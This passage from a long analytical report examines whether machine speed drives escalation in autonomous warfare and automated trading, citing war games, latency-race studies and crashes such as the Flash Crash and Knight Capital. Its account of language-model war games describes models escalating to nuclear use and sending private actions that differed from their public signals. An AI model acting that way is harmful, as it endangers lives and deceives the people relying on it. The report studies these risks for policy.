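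But unpredictable systems don't have to escalate. In Richardson's equations, an arms race stays stable if there is enough restraint, and designers can build restraint into a weapon. For example, a ship's defence system that can only shoot at incoming missiles can't respond by bombing an airfield. Ammunition is another limit, because people have to reload an empty launcher. Altmann and Sauer cite the two booksellers on Amazon as a real runaway interaction, but that escalation took days, so speed had little to do with it. Altmann and Sauer also accept that their mechanism doesn't apply if only one side has autonomous weapons.

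The last premise is that people will be too slow to intervene. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton describe an AI system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land along the Polish-Lithuanian border. The system proposes several responses, and the commanders have only minutes to choose. They can't verify the report in that time, so they rely on the machine even though a person gives the order. An experiment that Horowitz cites supports this concern. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid didn't flag and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

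However, people can set limits before fighting starts by restricting a weapon to certain targets, a certain area or a certain number of shots. Automation can also give leaders more time to think. Suppose a nuclear missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, the warning system takes five minutes to confirm the launch, and an order to retaliate takes ten minutes to carry out. Leaders then have ten minutes to decide. If better software confirms the launch in one minute, they have 14.

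### Where decisions set the pace

Removing human approval saves little time when the action itself is slow. The table assumes, for illustration, that approval always takes two minutes.

| Action | Time to carry it out | Reduction in total time without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an army division | 24 hours | 0.1% |
| Striking with a long-range missile | 30 minutes | 6% |
| Intercepting an incoming missile | 30 seconds | 80% |
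| Sending a command to a compromised computer | 1 second | 99% |

Logistics and political decisions slow most wars further. Troops need fuel and ammunition, and governments consult allies before widening a conflict. In a December 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a podcast and research organisation, Scharre said it might take several decades for large-scale war to move faster than people can manage. According to a summary of the interview, logistics set the pace of physical war, while cyber operations already run at machine speed.

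Missile defence shows why armed forces automate the fastest tasks. Suppose a ship's crew detects ten missiles 24 km away, approaching at 300 metres per second. The missiles will arrive in 80 seconds. If an interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach its target, the crew has 50 seconds to fire. If a person takes 20 seconds to approve each shot, the crew can stop two of the ten missiles. Giving the machine control is easy to defend in this case, because the ship would otherwise be lost.

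These examples suggest that a war is unlikely to run from start to finish at machine speed. But a fast local exchange can start a slower war. Suppose the automatic defences of two patrols shoot down each other's drones, and a stray missile then kills 40 sailors. The exchange lasts 90 seconds and ends when the launchers are empty. By the next morning, both governments face demands for retaliation, and neither knows whether the other meant to attack. A cyber operation could have a similar effect if it accidentally disrupted a nuclear warning network. Horowitz notes that some states use the same command systems for conventional and nuclear forces, which would make such an accident more dangerous.

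In this version of the argument, automation starts the crisis, but people can still stop it from becoming a war. Altmann and Sauer report that during the Cold War, people who checked false warnings of nuclear attack recognised them as false. They had up to 30 minutes to check a missile warning and several hours for bombers, and the false alarms had killed nobody. Leaders would find restraint much harder after an exchange with real casualties, even if a machine had caused it by mistake.

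### War games with people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020) reports the most direct war-game finding about speed. Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to allow. Some changed these settings to show the other side that they were serious. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation.

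These two findings suggest that a commander who hands more control to machines in order to look determined also removes the pause in which someone might notice a mistake. But the evidence comes from one exploratory game. People can't play at machine speed, so the designers or umpires of such a game have to decide what the machines do while nobody intervenes, and the result may partly reflect those choices. RAND also warned that machines would probably understand human de-escalation signals poorly, but it presented this as an implication for deterrence, not as something the game had measured.

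CSIS used a more controlled design in 2023. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups, only one of which knew how much AI the rival used. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which followed a script that escalated over three rounds from a territorial dispute to widespread conventional strikes.

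The two groups didn't differ significantly in how forceful their early responses were or in how they rated the risk of nuclear war. In the last round, the players who knew about the rival's AI preferred limited strikes, while those who didn't know chose more aggressive conventional attacks, arguing that a stronger blow would make up for their lack of information. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of six comparisons that CSIS reported. If knowing about the AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant at the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time.

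The findings of no difference are also weak. With about 15 people in each group, a standard test would detect a gap as large as one standard deviation only about three times in four, and smaller gaps less often. CSIS recommended larger studies with more players from outside the United States. The game also couldn't show whether restraint by the players would have calmed the crisis, because the rival escalated whatever they did.

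The CSIS game varied what players knew about the rival's AI and didn't vary speed, but players still discussed it. Some wanted to attack the part of the rival's network that supports decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Others worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its algorithms giving advice based on old information. An attack that slows a rival may therefore also make its decisions worse, which is dangerous if the rival has nuclear weapons.

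### War games with language models

Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran a simulation in which agents based on five language models made the decisions without human oversight. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the work, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method of making models follow instructions and behave acceptably. The models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it suggests that training can change how readily a model escalates. Because only one model lacked this training, other differences could explain the gap.

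Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in more detail. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved simultaneously. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers to show which was more severe.

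No model ever gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. In rare cases, a model launched an all-out nuclear attack. To simulate accidents, Payne also had the game occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told about the accident, so its opponent had to judge whether the action was deliberate. Governments would face the same problem after a mistaken exchange between autonomous weapons.

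Deadlines made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games against the other models but only 33% of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. One model seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. The samples are small. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. Between equal players, a complete reversal like this would happen by chance in one out of 32 sets of six games.

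These deadlines limited how long the fictional crisis could last, but they did not test machine speed. Both sides' actions took effect together, so a model gained nothing by answering sooner. The results therefore concern the models' judgement as defeat approached, and the same models might behave just as aggressively if each turn took a week.

| Game | Who made the decisions | What differed between groups or games | Evidence about speed |
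|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | People commanding autonomous systems | Autonomy settings, which the players chose | One report of unintended escalation |
| CSIS, 2023 | 29 experienced people | Knowledge of the rival's AI | None, except in discussion |
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five language models | The model and the scenario | None |
| Payne, 2026 | Three language models | The opponent and the scenario, including deadlines | None |

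A direct test would keep the decisions the same and change only how soon they take effect, as the comparisons of paused and live video games did. Researchers could record how an automated system responds to each situation, then run the same crisis with delays of a second, an hour and a day. Speed would be the cause if fights grew larger only with short delays, but the system's judgement would be at fault if they grew equally large with long ones. Such a test needs many repeated games. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, similarly called for replacing anecdotes with repeatable experiments that use carefully calibrated AI players.

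### What armed forces say and do

US officers often say that people will stay "in the loop", but Scharre, who led the team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, said in the 2025 interview that this is a widespread belief among officers and not official policy. The relevant policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, emphasises human judgement, and Brown, Gould and Hamilton complain that such terms remain vague. A captain who switches on a ship's automatic defence mode has used judgement, even though nobody then approves each shot.

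Armed forces have had such modes since at least the 1980s but have seldom used them in combat, and there have been accidents, including the Patriot incidents of 2003. Scharre described a more gradual change in offensive weapons, with militaries automating the work of finding targets, processing the information and presenting it to commanders. In Ukraine, drones had become far more numerous and important by late 2025, but people still controlled most of them remotely, and the drones didn't coordinate with one another. The war had not yet produced the opposing swarms that Altmann and Sauer feared.

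Faster targeting can weaken human approval without removing it. Suppose an officer has an hour to review ten possible targets, or six minutes each. If an AI system finds 60 in the same hour, the officer still approves every strike but has only one minute to check each target for errors. Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that approving a machine's suggested targets often amounts to trusting the machine. A rule that requires approval should therefore specify how much time and independent information the person must have.

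Policy on nuclear weapons is firmer. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. Horowitz says that Britain, China, France and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control these weapons. Horowitz is less certain about Russia, which has discussed an uncrewed nuclear torpedo designed to wait for years near an enemy coast. It is unclear whether the weapon exists.

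Promises about conventional weapons depend more on what rivals do. Work said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he admitted that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. This security dilemma explains the interest in agreements that would bind both sides.

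### Proposed agreements

Altmann and Sauer want a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They compare it with the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which prohibited one use of lasers without restricting others. By 2017, 19 governments had called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic because these weapons offer too large a military advantage.

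Horowitz proposes a more modest measure, an autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under that agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union shared information and gave notice of naval movements so that neither would mistake them for an attack. States would do the same for autonomous systems in the field. If a drone malfunctioned and crossed a border, its owner could quickly tell the other side. Horowitz thinks the naval agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only slightly, and he expects the new one to work best in peacetime.

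Such an agreement would help with the slower escalation after a fast exchange has ended, but not during an exchange that lasts 90 seconds. A message that an attack was an accident may also be hard to believe, since a state that attacked on purpose could send the same message. Evidence that would make the claim credible might reveal how the weapon works and help the rival improve its own.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose circuit breakers for the battlefield to stop an exchange already under way. A treaty would define a measure of escalation, based on changes in factors such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the measure rose too quickly, autonomous weapons on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks. Surveillance systems would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening.

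A stock exchange can pause all trading because every order passes through it, but no such authority exists in war. Brown, Gould and Hamilton recognise this and suggest that a treaty could require every state to build the pause mechanism into its weapons. They also accept that an aggressor might win by staying just below the limit, so they suggest that the measure should cover subtler forms of attack and leave defenders some freedom to respond.

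Two other difficulties could be harder to solve. The number of fronts and combatants changes over hours or days, so a circuit breaker for very fast fighting would have to track something quicker, such as shots per minute. An attacker could also trigger the pause by feeding false signals to the rival's sensors, then strike. A state could instead limit its own weapons without a treaty, much as the freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation stopped the trading agents without help from the exchange. A freeze that blocks only offensive action would leave the state less exposed, since its defences could keep firing.

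All these agreements are hard to verify because autonomy is mostly software. A drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner may be able to switch between the two by changing a setting. Counting drones, as inspectors count missiles, wouldn't show which ones wait for approval. Altmann and Sauer note that no state would open its weapons' software to inspection, and that a state that did could change the software back within minutes.

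They suggest checking afterwards instead. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that securely recorded its sensor data and all communication with its operators. If a state were suspected of an illegal autonomous attack, it would give the encrypted records to an international body. The body could use them to confirm that somebody had pressed a button before a missile was launched, but not whether that person had understood the decision. A series of approvals one second apart would be suspicious, though.

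The same records could make an incidents agreement more useful. A state whose drone had fired by mistake could release the records for that event, which would be stronger evidence of an accident than a telephone call. It would want to do so whenever the truth helped to avoid a war, so the arrangement wouldn't rely entirely on trust. But the rival would have to believe the records were genuine and wait for experts to examine them before retaliating.

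## Measured speed races in deployed markets

Trading programs race each other on stock exchanges all day. Researchers long had trouble seeing these races because ordinary market data include only new offers, cancellations and trades, not failed attempts to trade. If nine firms try to buy at a stale price and one succeeds, the data show a single purchase, just as they would if only one firm had tried.

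### Counting the losers

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured speed races using message records from the London Stock Exchange. Britain's financial regulator, where two of them worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the exchange about the shares of 350 large companies. The records cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

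Exchange message records include failed attempts to trade or cancel. A firm racing to trade at a stale price usually sends an order that must trade immediately or expire. If the shares are gone, the exchange replies that the order has expired. If the firm that posted the offer tries to withdraw it after someone has bought the shares, the exchange replies that the cancellation came too late.

The researchers counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network timed every message to a tenth of a microsecond (µs, a millionth of a second). The edge is a sensible place to measure who arrived first, because a firm can't speed up its message once it is inside the exchange.

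The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 µs. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived second, because the time the exchange's computers take to pass on messages varies slightly.

Races made up 22% of the trading volume in these shares. This figure depends on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It rises to 44% with a window of up to three milliseconds, but a wider window probably also includes some orders that coincided by chance.

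Six firms won 82% of the races and made 87% of the losing attempts. They sent about 80% of the orders that took offers in races but had posted only 42% of the offers taken, so much of the racing consists of a few very fast firms trading against slower ones.

In the original race model, the firms that post offers are as fast as their attackers. Aquilina and colleagues showed that the model also allows slow firms to post offers. A slow firm loses every race over its own offers, so its spread must cover a loss in every race. A fast firm that charges the same spread sometimes cancels in time, which saves it as much as it could have earned by attacking other firms' offers. Both kinds of firm can therefore post offers at the same prices.

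### What the races cost investors

The average race was worth only about £2, and one in five had lost money a second later. But a single share had 537 races a day, worth roughly £1,100 in total.

Investors pay for these races through wider spreads. Aquilina and colleagues divided race profits by the value of all trading outside races and got 0.53 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), or £5.30 on a £100,000 trade. Investors paid an average spread of just over three basis points, so a market design that ended the races would cut the cost of trading by about 17% if competition made the posting firms pass on the whole saving.

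The firms' results support this explanation. Firms that posted offers, even the fastest ones, lost money on the offers that others took in races and made a modest profit on the rest.

The total at stake was about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom. The researchers extrapolated this to about $5 billion a year for stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on the time window. The global figure is much less certain than the London measurements because the researchers assumed that other exchanges resemble one exchange over nine weeks in 2015. It also excludes futures, currencies and bonds, where similar races take place.

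The $5 billion is the prize, and the exchange's messages don't show how much firms spend on speed to win it. In the two-firm example, firms spent 60 to divide a prize of 100, but the real proportion could be higher or lower. Some of the spending may also help firms in other kinds of trading.

### Faster arbitrage on crypto exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges publish their trades for free but don't reveal who made them. Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *A Truckload of Satoshis*, used such data to look for one-way arbitrage, in which a trader converts one coin into another through a third because doing so gives a better price. Suppose one bitcoin buys either 30 ether or 582,012 dogecoin. If each dogecoin sells for more than about 0.0000516 ether, a trader with bitcoin gets more ether by buying dogecoin first.

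The researchers searched 36.5 billion trades on Binance, the largest exchange, from August 2017 to May 2023. They looked for pairs of trades in which the amount of the middle coin bought almost exactly matched the amount sold a fraction of a second later. They found 402 million likely pairs, which made up 0.94% of the exchange's volume. After fees, the estimated profit was $31.2 million, or about eight cents a pair.

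The time between the two trades shrank over the years, most clearly in pairs where the trader posted an offer, waited for someone to accept it and then sent the second order. The most common gap in this group fell from 70–80 ms to 0–10 ms, and nearly all the group's volume was in the faster band by the last few months of the data. These pairs account for only 28% of the arbitrage volume, but gaps also shortened in the rest.

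Nemmi and colleagues think competition is the likely cause. The fall in profits fits this explanation, since the average price advantage on Binance was 6 basis points over the whole period but only 3.8 in the second quarter of 2023. A comparison with Kraken, a smaller exchange, also fits, since the pairs there were slower and the average advantage was 28 basis points. However, a smaller exchange might have larger price gaps anyway because fewer people trade there.

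The data don't show a race directly, because the gap is the time between two trades that probably belong to one trader and doesn't measure that trader's lead over rivals. A program could send its two orders 5 ms apart and still start a second after a competitor. Traders also have a reason to hurry when they have no rivals, because the price of the middle coin may move before they sell it. Some may also have stopped waiting for confirmation of the first trade before sending the second order, which would shorten the gap without faster equipment. Researchers would need the failed orders, as in London, to determine whether traders were racing.

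### Higher prices without a race

A difference in pricing speed between online retailers can raise prices even if nobody tries to catch up. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, followed the prices of allergy medicines at five online retailers. Some could change prices every hour, while others did so only once a week. The faster retailers tended to charge less for the same products. In their economic model, this difference in speed lets prices rise above the competitive level without an agreement between the sellers.

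Suppose two shops sell goods that cost them nothing, and each shop's weekly sales are 100 minus twice its own price plus 1.5 times its rival's price.

| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same moment | $40.00 | $40.00 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| One shop can respond to the other | $47.83 | $42.93 | $3,288 | $3,687 |

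When both shops set prices at the same time, each charges $40 and neither can gain by changing its price alone. If one shop can respond within the hour and the other must keep its price for a week, the slow shop knows its rival will adjust to whatever price it sets. A cut would win the slow shop fewer customers than when both set prices at the same time, because the rival would cut too. It would also lose fewer customers by raising its price, since the rival would raise its own, though by less. The slow shop therefore charges more than $40, and so does the fast one.

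Both shops earn more than before, at their customers' expense. If the slow shop bought the same software and the two went back to setting prices at the same time, its profit would fall from $3,288 to $3,200. It therefore has a reason to stay slow, whereas a slow firm in the race for a stale price loses the prize.

The retail data fit this account but don't prove it, because the faster retailers might charge less for other reasons, such as lower costs. The effect doesn't depend on machine learning, since the fast shop in the example needs only a simple rule that responds to its rival's price. One remedy would be to make both shops set prices at the same moment. This resembles a batch auction, but the aim would be to stop one shop from reacting to the other rather than to end a race.

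### Speed bumps

Stock exchanges have tried to weaken the race by slowing orders down. These delays, called speed bumps, can apply to every order or only to those that try to trade against existing offers. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, compared the two designs in a laboratory, where they could see how much people spent on speed.

The experiment involved 56 students, most of whom played in groups of three. In each round, the first player whose order arrived could take a stale price worth 100 coins, unless a computer playing the firm that had posted the price cancelled it first. Cancelling took five seconds on average. Players' orders also took five seconds on average unless the players paid for speed from a budget of 10 or 20 coins. Spending the whole budget cut the average to between 0.5 and 2 seconds, depending on the group. The speed bumps added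 one, three or five seconds on average.

| Speed bump | Share of budget spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Fixed delay for everyone | 75.1% |
| Random delay for everyone | 71.1% |
| Fixed delay for the players only | 60.3% |
| Random delay for the players only | 58.7% |

A fixed delay for everyone had no effect because it left the order of arrival unchanged. Delaying only the players gave the computer time to cancel the stale price first. With a five-second delay, that price was still available only 37% of the time when the delay ended, so speed was worth less to the players. They spent about a fifth less on it but kept spending because they were still racing one another.

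The theory had also predicted that a random delay for everyone would make people spend more, since a fast player might get a lucky head start. But the students spent slightly less, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The pilot study used students and delays of seconds, so the size of the reduction may not carry over to firms that compete over microseconds.

IEX, a US exchange, delays all incoming orders by 350 µs. The delay is at least 35 times the usual winning margin in London, but it doesn't change which of two competing firms arrives first. It is mainly meant to protect offers already on the exchange. If the exchange can move such an offer to the new market price during those 350 µs, the firms racing to take it at the old price arrive too late.

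The field evidence on speed bumps is mixed. Khapko and Zoican cite a study by Hu, who found that spreads narrowed after US regulators approved IEX as a national exchange. In 2015, TSX Alpha in Toronto began delaying only orders that take existing offers, by a random one to three milliseconds. One study found that trading then became harder or more expensive across the market, while another found no direct effect. The exchange changed its fees at the same time, so the delay's own effect is hard to isolate.

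Weather provided a cleaner test of slower trading. Some firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, and heavy rain disrupts the signal. Khapko and Zoican report that Shkilko and Sokolov found that trading conditions for other investors improved when it rained. Rain slows only the firms that use microwave links, so it reduces their lead over other traders, whereas IEX's delay leaves that lead intact.

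### Selling priority on a blockchain

An exchange could also sell the right to go first. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, began doing this on 17 April 2025. Until then, it handled transactions in order of arrival. Messages reach it over public networks with unpredictable delays, so a slightly faster connection doesn't reliably help. Traders instead sent many copies of the same transaction, hoping one would arrive first, and paid a fee for every copy that failed.

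Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, modelled this as a lottery in which a trader's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies sent. If N traders compete for a prize worth V and each copy costs C, each trader does best by sending this many copies:

(N − 1)V / (N²C)

With five traders, a $100 prize and a cost of $1 per copy, each trader sends 16 copies. The 80 copies cost $80, so the traders keep only $20 of the prize between them. If each sent a single copy, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning.

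Under the new system, Timeboost, traders submit secret bids for each minute of priority. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. During that minute, everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 ms. In the model, the losing bidders send fewer copies of their transactions because they are less likely to win the race. The total number of copies falls, even though the winner sends more than the losers.

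Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four similar networks during the two months before and after the change. They counted a transaction as a repeat if an identical one had appeared within a two-second window. Relative to the other networks, repeats on Arbitrum fell and the platform's revenue from failed copies and auction payments rose. In a separate analysis of Arbitrum alone, adjusted for trading volume and other conditions, repeats fell by about 36% to 44% and this revenue roughly doubled.

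These results are encouraging, but only one network made the change, so an unrelated event on Arbitrum at about the same time could have produced some of the effect. The study also can't measure what traders spend on equipment or on working out their bids.

The traders may not benefit, because in the model the opportunities are worth the same and the platform takes a larger share. Everyone else gains because failed copies use less of the network's capacity. This arrangement could appeal to stock exchanges, which earn money by selling fast connections and might lose that income under batch auctions. A priority auction would give them another source of income.

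### Taiwan's move away from batch auctions

Budish and his colleagues argued that batch auctions would end the race and narrow spreads. Khapko and Zoican describe a laboratory experiment by Aldrich and López Vargas that supports this argument. Trading conditions in the experiment were better with frequent batch auctions than with continuous trading. However, the best evidence from a real stock market suggests the opposite.

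The Taiwan Stock Exchange shortened the interval between its batch auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and replaced them with continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge reports that Lee and colleagues studied the switch and found that shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices reflected information better. Large companies' share prices reflected information only marginally better.

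This challenges the idea that batching suits thinly traded shares best. Du and Zhu's calculations suggested intervals of seconds or minutes for small companies, but their formula gives only a lower bound on the best number of auctions. The Taiwanese result suggests that small companies' shares may need to trade considerably more often than that.

The result is weaker evidence against the tenth-of-a-second auctions that Budish and his colleagues had in mind. News that arrives at a random moment waits half an interval on average before it can affect the price, which is 2.5 seconds with five-second auctions and 50 ms with auctions every tenth of a second. Aldridge's own model, which ranks batch auctions below both ordinary exchanges and private trading venues, also includes this delay as a disadvantage of batch auctions. Shorter intervals could therefore remove much of the disadvantage.

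Taiwan's switch also increased the losses of individual investors in smaller companies, while faster traders captured more of the gains. The race model predicts this result when an exchange starts to reward the first order to arrive. A regulator would have to weigh those losses, and any new spending on speed, against better prices and easier trading, but the reported results don't include a figure for that spending.

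Several European exchanges run batch auctions alongside continuous trading, but these auctions can't show how well a market would work with batch auctions alone. They depend on continuous markets to find the right price. According to Aldridge, the European regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in them took their prices from other markets.

### Which programs can compete

None of these studies measured how much of the trading used machine learning. The London messages record who sent each order and when, but not what kind of program chose it, and the Binance data don't include the trader's identity. Aquilina and colleagues describe the opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that speed mostly decides who gets them. They also note that firms have moved trading programs from software into specially designed hardware. Both points suggest that the programs follow simple rules at the moment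 of trading, although a firm could use a learned model beforehand to choose the numbers in those rules.

*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) analyzes more than a year of price data from CME, a large US futures exchange. In busy moments, the exchange's data feed sends a packet of updates about every 7.5 µs, so a program has only that long to process each packet before the next arrives. Maciejewski's own system typically updates its record of the market in about 1 µs.

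As a program's processing time increases, its total delay grows faster, because packets arrive in bursts and have to wait. In simulations with the real arrival times, a program that needed 16 µs per packet took at least twice that long for the slowest 1% of packets. For a program that needed 32 µs, the figure was four to five times its processing time. When the simulation spread the same number of packets randomly over time, packets hardly ever had to wait for the 16 µs program.

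Learned models are far slower than this. The small model in Shin and colleagues' shooting game typically took about 2 ms to respond, enough time for the CME feed to send more than 260 packets. At 64 tokens a second, a language model needs about 16 ms to generate one token. That is more than a thousand times the usual winning margin in London. It is also longer than the gap between the two trades in most of the recent Binance pairs where the trader first posted an offer. A much smaller learned model built into hardware might be fast enough, but it would be very different from a system that reads the news and reasons about it.

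Most of the remedies would not let a large language model compete in these races either. Suppose a trader on Arbitrum buys priority but uses a language model that takes 800 ms to respond. A rival program that responds in 5 ms has to wait an extra 200 ms, but its order still arrives almost 600 ms earlier. A speed bump of a few milliseconds makes even less difference.

Five-second batch auctions like those Taiwan used to run would help much more. If signals arrive at random moments, a trading agent with an action age of one second could respond to four out of five of them before the next auction. It would then compete with the fast programs on price. But Taiwan abandoned the slow auctions that would give a large model this chance, and results for the shares of smaller companies improved afterwards.

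## Failures of fast automated systems and what stopped them

The trading records from London and Binance mostly cover ordinary days. On a few other days, fast systems failed so badly that investigators reconstructed what happened, sometimes second by second. The four best-known cases involved rule-based programs, except possibly some news-reading software in 2013.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. They recovered almost as fast. The fullest official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It traces the fall to E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500.

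| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency trading firms, which had bought about 3,300 contracts, begin to sell, and the price drops 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price drops another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
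| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| By 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours. The program's users may not have noticed that this rule created a feedback loop, in which the program sold faster as turmoil raised trading volume, even if no new buyers had arrived. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If fast firms then passed contracts back and forth until volume tripled, it would sell 2,700.

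Meanwhile, buyers withdrew, and standing offers to buy E-minis fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The five-second pause was too short for a person to work out what was happening, but a program that reacts in a millisecond could have gone through 5,000 cycles in that time. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51, so the fall must have ended because buyers returned. The timing is consistent with the pause having brought them back, but a single event can't prove it.

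Other pauses made matters worse. Many firms' programs stopped trading individual shares when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. Each firm's precaution was sensible, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders were then matched with placeholder offers to buy, which firms post at prices where they never expect to trade. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Freezing the AI agents helped in Wang and Saxena's simulation because the agents were selling and the value traders stayed in the market, whereas the firms that stopped trading in 2010 included the buyers.

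The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law estimates the loss at about $1 trillion in market value. Most of that value returned within the hour, so the lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom and whose trades were not canceled.

### The dispute over its cause

The regulators concluded that the fund's sale started the fall and that fast firms added to it when they began to sell. The same article overstates this finding when it claims the regulators found that high-frequency trading programs were the main cause of the crash.

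*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared the fast firms' trading on 6 May with the three days before and found that they had not changed their behaviour when prices collapsed. They normally held only a few thousand contracts at a time, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Aldridge summarises the result by saying that fast traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it, which is close to the regulators' view. The remaining disagreement is mostly about blame. If the firms traded as they did every day, the crash came from an unusually large disturbance that the market's normal trading could not damp.

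CME, the exchange that runs E-mini trading, objected to the other half of the official account, pointing out that the fund's orders made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran.

In 2015, US prosecutors alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the flash crash of May 6, 2010 by misleading other traders. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means posting orders without intending to trade so that others see a false picture of supply. Prosecutors said that his program's orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders on display in the E-mini market at times that day. He switched the program off about five minutes before the market reached its low, so his orders could have contributed to the market's fragility but not to the final plunge.

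### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes without anyone attacking it. According to the SEC's 2013 enforcement order, a technician installing new software on eight servers had missed one. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

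When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders arrived with that setting active, and the eighth server began trading. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares, and had not retested Power Peg. The program therefore kept sending orders without tracking how many shares had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

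Knight's staff had to find the fault before they could stop the program, and the firm lost about $10 million a minute while they searched. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the search, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

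The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. At the average rate of trading, the positions passed that limit in about one second. Even an enforced limit 100 times higher would have stopped the program within a minute and a half. Outside investors rescued Knight with $400 million a few days later, and the SEC fined it $12 million.

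### The false Associated Press tweet

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. US share indices fell by about 1% within roughly three minutes, briefly cutting the value of the S&P 500 companies by about $136 billion. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report, and prices had recovered by about 1:13. The exchanges did not halt the market because a halt required a fall of 7%.

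The evidence on this case is much thinner, consisting mainly of press reports and price records. These don't show how many sellers were people, how many were programs that read news, and how many were programs that reacted to the falling price, so it is uncertain how far the sellers were reacting to one another. The correction came quickly because reporters at the White House could see that nothing had exploded. A false report about a small company's accounts would take much longer to refute.

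### The Patriot incidents

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can classify incoming objects and fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

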